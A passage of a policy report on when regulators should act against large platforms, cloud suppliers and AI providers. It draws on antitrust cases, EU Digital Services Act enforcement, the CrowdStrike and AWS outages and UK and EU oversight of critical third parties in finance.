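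Supporters of early intervention can cite the case as an example of acting too late. In August 2012, the FTC could have tried to stop the purchase while Instagram was still a separate company. By the trial, Meta had owned Instagram for about 13 years and had redesigned it. Dechert's *FTC v. Meta Platforms* (2025) explains that the government faces no time limit for challenging a merger, but that changes in the market and the difficulty of finding a remedy can prevent a challenge in practice.

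The case also supports waiting, because strong competition arrived without government help. Facebook's market is a standard example of one that tips to a single company, but TikTok largely avoided this problem by choosing videos to match people's interests, so new users didn't need friends there. The authorities were slow to see how much this mattered. TikTok had been in the US for two years when the FTC sued, but the court's 2021 and 2022 opinions did not mention it. If the government had broken up Meta in 2020 to restore competition in sharing with friends, it would have designed the remedy around an activity that was already shrinking.

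The judge decided only that Meta is not a monopolist now, and did not rule on whether buying Instagram had reduced competition, so the ruling does not show that the purchases were harmless. An independent Instagram might have served users and advertisers better in the six years before TikTok arrived, but nobody can observe that alternative. TikTok's success also depended on cheap mobile data, better algorithms and the spread of smartphones, which only 35% of Americans owned in 2011. A regulator who waits for a new rival is relying on similar developments.

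The FTC appealed in January 2026. In October, it was still asking the appeals court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). The Congressional Research Service thinks an appeal may be difficult because much of the ruling rests on factual findings, which appeals courts usually overturn only for clear error.

A Senate bill, S. 130, would focus more on acquisitions at the time they are made. It would stop companies with more than 50% of a market, or other significant market power, from buying firms that have a "reasonable probability" of competing with them. But whether a company exceeds 50% depends on how a court defines the market. On the 2025 figures, Meta's share would be above 50% if the market excluded YouTube and well below 50% if it included YouTube.

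A threshold based on users or training compute avoids this problem. That is a considerable advantage for AI, where products may change as much during a five-year lawsuit as social media did. But some questions of definition remain, since the EU still had to decide what kind of service ChatGPT was.

### Google Shopping and the speed of EU cases

The European Commission started much earlier with Google but still took years to finish. In November 2010 it began to investigate whether Google was favouring its own price comparison service in search results. It negotiated over voluntary changes but judged Google's offers insufficient. In June 2017 it fined the company €2.42 billion and ordered it to treat rival services equally. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in September 2024.

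The investigation lasted more than six and a half years. Google then had to comply in 2017, while its appeals continued for another seven years. It could redesign its search page within months of the decision, but the order could not help any comparison site that had already lost its visitors and closed.

The European Court of Auditors' *The Commission’s EU merger control and antitrust proceedings* (2020) reports that the European Commission took about four years on average to reach a formal decision in a competition investigation, and up to eight years in several cases. Complex cases against dominant companies, including digital ones, took particularly long. The auditors warned that acting after a problem has emerged may be too late in digital markets, and that other companies may lose much of their revenue or go out of business in the meantime.

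The same department of the Commission also reviews mergers. EU law sets deadlines for these reviews but not for investigations of a company's conduct. The department generally has 25 working days for the first stage, and it met its deadlines in all 13 merger cases that the auditors examined. This suggests that deadlines help, although mergers are probably easier to decide, since 94% of those notified between 2010 and 2017 raised no concerns. Working quickly also meant that the Commission relied heavily on information from the merging companies, and it did not have enough staff to check all of it.

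Companies caused some of the delay in conduct cases by answering the Commission's questions late, some by four to eight months and the worst by a year and a half. The Commission could have issued interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply during an investigation. But it had to prove "irreparable harm to competition", and it feared the extra work would slow down the main case. It first used this power under the current rules in October 2019. Its later order to Meta to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp suggests it has become more willing to use it.

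Caution has some benefits. In each year from 2010 to 2019, the European Commission fully or partly won between 72% and 95% of the competition cases that EU courts decided. Faster decisions based on less evidence might have failed more often, and a lost case can leave a regulator with nothing after years of work.

The European Court of Auditors also found weaknesses in how the Commission monitored markets. The Commission had completed only four sector inquiries since 2005, and the one on e-commerce occupied about 15 full-time staff for 18 to 24 months. Merger reviews were triggered by turnover thresholds, which were poorly suited to digital companies. A young company with many users and little revenue, such as Instagram in 2012, can be worth a great deal to a dominant buyer without reaching such a threshold.

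### Temu and the wait after designation

Once the Commission has designated a large service under the Digital Services Act, it can enforce the Act's stricter duties without defining a market or proving dominance. It still has to prove that the company has broken the rules, which can take a long time, as in Temu's case.

The Commission designated Temu on 31 May 2024 and sent its first questions four weeks later. It moved quickly to open formal proceedings, doing so on 31 October, about a month after the stricter duties began. It issued preliminary findings nine months later and fined Temu €200 million on 28 May 2026, almost two years after the designation.

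Temu breached the Digital Services Act by failing to assess its risks adequately. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the company relied on general information about online shopping and seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. When an independent organisation bought goods on Temu for the Commission, a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained too much of a harmful chemical or had detachable parts that posed a suffocation hazard. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, reports that Temu disagrees with the decision and considers the fine disproportionate.

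Once fined, Temu had three months to propose how it would remedy the breach. The Commission accepted its plan on 26 October 2026, nearly 29 months after the designation, and Temu still had to carry it out.

Temu's was nevertheless the fastest of the three cases that had led to fines under the Act by early November 2026, according to the dates that the European Commission publishes:

| Service | Designated | Proceedings opened | Fined | Designation to fine |
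|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | April 2023 | December 2023 | December 2025, €120 million | 31 months |
| Temu | May 2024 | October 2024 | May 2026, €200 million | 24 months |
| AliExpress | April 2023 | March 2024 | July 2026, €550 million | 39 months |

PPC Land notes that the Act sets no deadline for concluding proceedings. A threshold can therefore set the date a company's duties begin while leaving the timing of enforcement open.

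The threshold had some effect before the fine, because the designation required Temu to write the risk assessment, which gave the Commission a document to compare with the product tests. Some companies may also correct problems during an investigation, so the date of a fine is not a reliable measure of when customers became safer. The European Court of Auditors similarly complained that the Commission reported mostly on its activities in competition work and said little about their impact.

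### Grok and TikTok Lite

A service can also become more dangerous after it has crossed a threshold, without any sudden growth. X entered the stricter tier in April 2023, and people later began using Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 of these images an hour, according to the research group AI Forensics, cited in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026).

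The Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems on 26 January 2026. By 6 November, more than nine months later, its public record listed no findings in the case. In July, the Commission had accepted a plan from X following an earlier fine for other breaches.

The risk came from what the new feature could do, so the user count did not reveal it. The Act requires a risk assessment before such a launch, but this may not help in time, because officials may learn whether the company did it properly only after people have started using the feature. A decision a year later is also unlikely to help a victim much, since others may have copied and shared the image by then.

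The Commission acted much faster over TikTok Lite's rewards. On 22 April 2024 it opened proceedings and said it intended to impose interim measures. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later. In August, the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok and closed the case, less than four months after opening it.

TikTok and X were both already in the stricter tier, so the threshold doesn't explain the difference between the two cases. The European Commission's early threat of a temporary order against TikTok probably helped, and its record lists no similar threat over Grok. It probably also helped that TikTok could suspend a new feature without losing much.

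TikTok's response suggests a way for AI regulators to act quickly, before deciding a whole case. A law could let them suspend one new feature for 30 days unless the provider produced a credible risk assessment from before the launch. If the suspension proved unnecessary, the provider would lose a month's use of the feature but not the rest of its service. The regulator would need staff who could evaluate the assessment before the order lapsed.

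The Commission could investigate Grok's image tool under the stricter rules because the tool was part of X, which had already been designated for its social network. A separate app with the same tool might have had few users, or no clear duty to publish how many it had. The user threshold therefore gave the Commission a power it might otherwise have lacked, although it did not produce a fast decision.

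### Services that regulators left alone

Withdrawing stricter rules need not cause harm. The European Commission designated the adult site Stripchat under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and ended the designation on 27 May 2025, after its user numbers had stayed below the threshold of 45 million for a year. The stricter duties applied for another four months, so Stripchat had to meet them for at least 16 months after falling below the threshold. This delay protected users but burdened the company. The Act's general duties continued to apply afterwards.

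No evident harm followed from the withdrawal of Stripchat's designation, but the Commission opened proceedings against the site the same day and issued preliminary findings in March 2026. It took both steps on the same dates against Pornhub and XNXX, two adult sites that remained in the stricter tier, so Stripchat's exit is less likely to have caused the problems. However, harm may be harder to notice at a site that no longer has to undergo annual audits or assess its systemic risks.

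Wikipedia is a better example of restraint in enforcement. It has about 151 million monthly users in the EU, more than TikTok, and has been in the stricter tier since April 2023. The European Commission's record lists no requests for information to Wikipedia and no proceedings against it. Wikipedia must still meet that tier's duties, but the Commission has used its investigators elsewhere, with no obvious ill effects.

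Formal action is less common than the well-known cases suggest, and crossing the threshold often leads to a period of supervision without a formal case. Of the 28 services in the stricter tier in early November 2026, the Commission had opened proceedings against 12 and fined three. Some of the other 16 may have undetected problems, and three of them had joined the tier only in August.

### Why known cases exaggerate failure

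We can't infer from these cases how often waiting fails, because people rarely write about a regulator who waited and was right. Suppose regulators decide to wait 100 times, and five of those decisions turn out badly. If journalists and researchers write about four of the five failures but only two of the 95 successes, two-thirds of the published cases will be failures, although waiting failed only 5% of the time.

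The Instagram decision looks easier in hindsight than it was. In 2012, officials needed a way to distinguish that purchase from many others that would never matter. A rule blocking every purchase of a promising small company would have caught Instagram, but it would also have blocked harmless deals and made it harder for founders to sell their companies. To judge such a rule, we would need to track the harmless deals as well.

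Regulators have collected little evidence about the effects of their decisions. The European Court of Auditors found that the Commission had studied the effects of only a few of its competition decisions, and that these were not chosen as a representative sample. The auditors also selected their own cases by risk rather than at random. Their four-year average covers the Commission's formal decisions more generally, so it is better evidence about speed than the Google Shopping case alone.

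Some biases work in the other direction and make waiting to regulate look safer than it is. A company that might have competed with Facebook but never found investors leaves no court record, and an ongoing problem may leave no incident report. If nobody measures these losses, the number of scandals is a poor guide to how much we underestimate the harm of waiting.

A regulator could reduce both kinds of bias by deciding in advance which cases to follow. For example, it could list every AI service that came within 20% of a user threshold, record whether it intervened in each case, and examine them all two years later using the same method. The Commission's public record includes designated services that never faced a formal case, but it leaves out services that stayed below 45 million users, which are the most useful for learning what happens when a regulator waits.

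## Case histories of cloud and other shared infrastructure

User thresholds are based on the number of people who use a service directly, so they can miss a supplier whose customers are other businesses. The American security company CrowdStrike had about 29,000 customers in early 2024. On 19 July that year, one of its updates crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals around the world. Even if each computer had counted as a user, the total would have been less than a fifth of the 45 million-user threshold in the EU's Digital Services Act.

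AI models can become infrastructure in the same way. A bank may buy fraud detection software from a firm that built it on another company's model. The bank's customers then depend on a model developer they have never dealt with, and that developer may record only the software firm as an API customer. This dependence often becomes visible only when the supplier fails.

### The CrowdStrike and Amazon failures

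CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows, where one error can crash the whole computer. The company regularly sends the software small files that describe new kinds of attack. The file the company sent on 19 July required the software to check 21 pieces of data, but the software supplied only 20. When the software looked for the missing one, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking tool had let the file pass, and the company sent it to customers everywhere at once instead of trying it on a small group first.

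CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, many of the computers could no longer start normally, and technicians had to repair them one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, used a model to estimate direct losses of $5.4 billion at the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft.

The second failure began late on 19 October 2025, US Pacific time, at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other businesses. Many AWS services in the northern Virginia data centres depend on a database called DynamoDB, and automated programs keep the database's internet address up to date. One of these programs was running late and replaced a new address record with an old one. Another then deleted the old record because it was out of date. This left the address empty, so other systems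 could not find the database.

Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but the systems that start new servers and distribute traffic had also stopped working properly. Full recovery took about 15 hours. Ookla, which runs the outage-tracking site Downdetector, counted more than 17 million user reports, covering over 3,500 companies. Lloyds Bank customers in the UK had trouble reaching their accounts, and the AI search engine Perplexity went down. Parametrix estimated that US companies had direct losses of $500 million to $650 million.

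Neither company had just crossed a size threshold or grown unusually fast. Both failures started with a small technical error, and the damage depended on how many organisations relied on the supplier and how quickly they could recover. An incident trigger would have given no warning either, because in both cases the first incident caused the damage.

### What regulators knew and what they could do

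Years earlier, in July 2021, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had said that new policy measures were needed to address the concentration of cloud services among a few suppliers. That December, an outage in the same AWS region disrupted many online services. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of financial firms, found that supplier problems were the leading cause of the operational incidents firms reported to it in 2022 and 2023.

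Financial regulators' powers over suppliers were still incomplete when CrowdStrike's update failed. The EU had passed its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), but it did not apply until January 2025. The UK Parliament had created a regime for "critical third parties" in 2023, but the regulators had not finished the rules. A 1962 law allowed US bank regulators to examine the services that suppliers perform for banks, but gave them no authority over the same suppliers' work for airlines or hospitals.

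When AWS failed, the UK rules had been in force for more than nine months, but they applied to nobody because the Treasury had not yet designated any supplier. The obvious candidates were already known, and AWS had written that it was preparing for the regime on the assumption that it would be designated.

It's less clear that designation would have prevented the outage. The fault depended on unusual timing between two programs, which a test might not have reproduced. Designation could more plausibly have improved the recovery, by making AWS rehearse the loss of a major region and tell regulators promptly which services had failed.

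### Designating suppliers instead of counting users

The EU and UK regimes both start from the harm that a supplier's failure would do to the financial system:

| | EU, under DORA | UK critical third parties regime |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | Three EU financial supervisory agencies | The Treasury, generally on the regulators' recommendation |
| Main criteria | Effect of a failure on the financial system, importance of the firms that rely on the supplier, reliance for critical functions, ease of substitution | Importance of the services to essential activities, number and type of firms that rely on the supplier |
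| Designations | 19 companies in November 2025 | Four companies in July 2026 and five in November 2026 |
| Main powers | Demand information, inspect, recommend changes, fine companies that don't cooperate | Demand information, make and enforce rules, require tests, commission expert reviews |

DORA addresses hidden dependence by requiring financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, including the subcontractors behind services that support critical functions. The three agencies combine the registers to see which suppliers appear most often. They can therefore designate a supplier as critical based on its customers' reports, even if it has never published how many users it has.

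The agencies published their first list on 18 November 2025. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* reports that the list includes the European arms of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg and the telecoms company Orange. It does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or CrowdStrike. The list still had 19 providers when the UK made its first designations in July 2026, according to Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system*.

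Listing a provider under DORA gives regulators only partial control over it. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) point out in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that authority over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries. The AWS outage illustrates the problem because it began in Virginia. DORA's overseers also mostly issue recommendations. If a provider ignores these, national authorities can ultimately make banks suspend or end their contracts with it, but that could cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent.

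HM Treasury named Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and Oracle as the UK's first critical third parties in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). Oversight began on 13 July 2026, 18 months after the rules took effect and nearly nine months after the AWS outage. According to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, designated suppliers must test how they would cope with severe scenarios, assess their own compliance and report incidents in stages to regulators and affected firms.

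The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 to its list of critical third parties on 17 November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Banks use Form3's technology to process payments, but few members of the public have an account with the company, so a user threshold would miss it.

None of the nine companies was designated as an AI developer. Oversight could cover some AI indirectly, because Microsoft, Google and AWS sell access to frontier models through their cloud businesses. But it applies only to services that matter to the whole financial system, so a designated company's AI products are not automatically covered. A bank that buys a model directly from Anthropic or OpenAI is using a supplier outside the regime.

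The regime is also limited to the resilience of services, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). A model that stopped answering would clearly be a resilience problem, but an update that made it slightly worse at judging loan applications at 50 banks might not be, because every system could keep running while thousands of people received wrong decisions.

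### The EU's investigations of Amazon and Microsoft

The European Commission approached cloud dependence through competition law. On the same day that the financial agencies published their list, the Commission opened two investigations into whether to designate AWS and Microsoft's Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, although neither met the Act's numerical thresholds. It opened a third into whether the Act's duties suit cloud services.

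Such large businesses could fall below the thresholds because of how the Act counts users. For cloud services, an end user is someone who uses the service in return for payment. A person who watches a film or checks a bank balance on a website that AWS hosts does not count as an AWS user.

The News International reports that the Amazon and Microsoft investigations ended in designation. On 28 April 2026, the European Commission named cloud computing as an area for particular attention, but it listed no cloud service among the 23 services it had designated by then. If the report is right, the designations came after that date, and because the Act gives companies six months to comply, the duties could not have applied before late October 2026, a year after the outage.

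Gatekeeper duties could reduce the harm from a cloud failure if they made it easier for customers to move their data or use two suppliers together, but they wouldn't directly make the service more reliable. This remedy is also slow, because a bank has to rebuild and test its systems before it can benefit from a right to leave its supplier.

### The dispute over "wait and see" in UK finance

The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), a UK parliamentary report published on 20 January, accused the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA of taking a risky "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. It also wanted the Bank and the FCA to stress-test how financial firms would cope with a market shock caused by AI.

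All three rejected the criticism in replies published in April. The Treasury argued that existing rules already require firms to manage technology risks, including those from AI. It was gathering evidence on suppliers and expected to make its first designations that year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The FCA pointed to its rules on consumer protection and the accountability of senior managers, and to programmes in which firms can test AI with its support. The FCA regards AI as already within its authority (Wiles, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*, 2026).

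The Bank gave the most detailed reply. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, listed surveys, discussions with firms, a consortium on AI risks and guidance on managing models. Breeden wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that posed systemic risk, but that the risk was likely to grow, "potentially rapidly". The Bank was analysing AI scenarios and working to add them to its cyber and operational tests. It was also developing simulations to test whether AI trading agents might all buy or sell at once.

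The Bank was right that this isn't passive waiting, because financial firms have baseline duties whatever AI they use, and regulators can act against those firms without any threshold being met. But most of the measures on Breeden's list are for gathering information or guiding the firms that buy AI, and put no duties on the companies that supply it. Breeden wrote that an AI supplier "could be designated" if its failure threatened financial stability, but the reply set no level of dependence that would trigger designation and no deadline for deciding.

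The Bank and FCA's 2026 survey suggests that rules on buyers are a weak substitute for rules on suppliers. A bank can be legally responsible for a model it cannot inspect. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they got from other companies, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts, and more than half had difficulty applying the rules on model risk to models they had bought.

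By early December 2026, the Treasury had met the committee's deadline for the largest cloud providers but not for AI developers as such. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* links the July designations to both the AWS outage and the committee's report. The outage and the report may have hurried a process already under way, since officials had started collecting evidence before the report came out.

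### Measuring dependence on AI suppliers

Ten days before the AWS outage, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, published a set of measures that could show this dependence earlier. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) groups them by what a regulator needs to know:

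- how many of a firm's AI applications come from other companies, use pre-trained models or run outside its own premises;
- how many critical services depend on outside AI;
- how many of those services share one supplier, or a group of closely connected suppliers;
- how much it would cost to switch, how long it would take and how many competitors exist;
- how many systemically important firms, with what share of the sector's assets, use outside AI for critical operations.

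Few authorities collect enough data to calculate most of these indicators. The Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half collected data on AI every year, and none collected it more often. Most of the surveys and reporting schemes were voluntary, and the authorities generally did not question AI suppliers. A few authorities tried to measure how critical a service was, usually by asking the firm that used it. The Board found little evidence that anyone was examining ease of substitution in depth.

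Banks may also define third-party models differently. If two banks each buy a model and modify it, one may report it as a third-party model and the other as its own. They would then appear to differ even if their dependence is the same.

The British surveys show how much the choice of measure matters. Between 2024 and 2026, the third-party share of "high-materiality" AI systems, the ones that matter most to a firm, rose from 35% to 53%. But high-materiality systems fell from 16% to about 7% of all reported systems, because firms added many minor ones. Combining these figures gives two opposite trends:

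| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of high-materiality systems that come from third parties | 35% | 53% |
| Share of third-party systems that are high-materiality | About 16% | About 10% |

The number of high-materiality systems from outside suppliers grew by more than half, as the total number of high-materiality systems also rose. A regulator who watched only the second measure might miss this and conclude that dependence was becoming less serious. The first measure is the better warning because adding unimportant chatbots can improve the second without making a bank safer.

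The timing of surveys also matters, because the Bank and the FCA run theirs every two years. If the third-party share rose steadily and the law had set a trigger at 40%, the share would have crossed it about seven months after the 2024 survey, and regulators would have found out some 17 months later.

### Which measures could trigger duties for AI providers

The share of critical functions that depend on outside AI describes the whole sector, so it can't identify which company should face new duties. It works better as a signal to collect more detailed data. To set a trigger for a particular provider, a regulator would need to know which critical functions rely on that provider and how large the affected firms are.

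Common suppliers are the strongest candidate because this measure captures indirect dependence, which user counts miss. In a sector of ten banks with equal assets, four might buy AI directly from developer A, three might use fraud software that another firm built on A's model, and three might buy from developer B. A count of direct contracts would show that A supports banks with 40% of the sector's assets, but the true figure is 70%. If both developers run their models on the same cloud service, all ten banks depend on that service. The calculation only works if the register records every important subcontractor.

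The Financial Stability Board warns that these supply chains are among the hardest things to assess. A survey described in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) found that concentration arises particularly in models and computing power, where firms have few alternatives. The survey covered the organisers' professional contacts, so its findings may not represent the whole sector, but they suggest that a trigger should cover the models and computing power underlying the product a bank buys.

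Ease of substitution is just as important but much harder to quantify. Public rankings of price and performance can show that a rival model is equally good, but not how long a bank would need to rewrite its instructions to the model, check the new answers and satisfy its own risk managers. A practical test would compare the time a firm needs to switch with the longest interruption it can tolerate. If a bank's payment check can be down for at most four hours and switching takes three months, the bank has no usable substitute, however many competitors its supplier has.

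Firms could measure this in a drill by running a critical service on its backup for a day. The results would still be too optimistic if every firm chose the same backup. Suppose developer A handles 60% of the sector's requests, B handles 25% and C handles 15%. If A fails, B and C must together handle two and a half times their normal load. Even if each bank has passed its own drill, B and C might not have enough spare computing power to serve all the banks at once. The regulator therefore has to look at the firms' plans together.

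Real outages offer another way to measure dependence. *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2024), a working paper cited by the Financial Stability Board, found links between ChatGPT outages and changes in trading volume and price movements. Regulators could look for similar changes in payments or customer complaints whenever a major model goes down. A visible effect from a short outage would be an early warning, but the absence of one might only mean that the outage happened at a quiet time.

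These measures suit different legal consequences:

| Measure | Suitable consequence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party share of critical functions | More frequent and detailed reporting | Firms decide for themselves what is critical |
| Share of sector assets whose critical functions depend on one supplier | A deadline for deciding whether to designate it | Hidden subcontractors |
| Tested time to switch, compared with the tolerable interruption | Backup and recovery duties | Many firms may rely on the same backup |

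Automatic designation would be hard to justify while the data are this uneven, but a trigger could require a decision instead. For example, once a supplier supported critical functions at firms with 20% of the sector's assets, the Treasury would have six months to designate it or publish its reasons for not doing so. The 20% threshold is debatable, but a deadline would have exposed the UK's 18-month wait much sooner. The published reasons would resemble the written justification that US regulators must give when they leave a failing bank open.

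Some duties don't need a trigger. CrowdStrike could have limited the damage from its faulty update by sending it to a small group of computers first. A rule could similarly require AI providers to introduce major model changes gradually and let business customers keep the old version for a time. This would cost a small company little, and it would also help with updates that change a model's judgments without causing an outage, which rules focused on resilience may not cover.

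Such measures are easier to apply in finance than in most sectors because financial regulators can make banks report their suppliers. CrowdStrike's failure also affected hospitals, airlines and schools, which often have no equivalent register of suppliers. An AI regulator could ask developers to name their largest customers in essential services, but a developer may not know who uses the products those customers sell. The software firm that sells such a product usually knows both the developer and the users. If it had to tell hospitals and other essential services which model its product runs on, they could report the dependence before an outage occurred.
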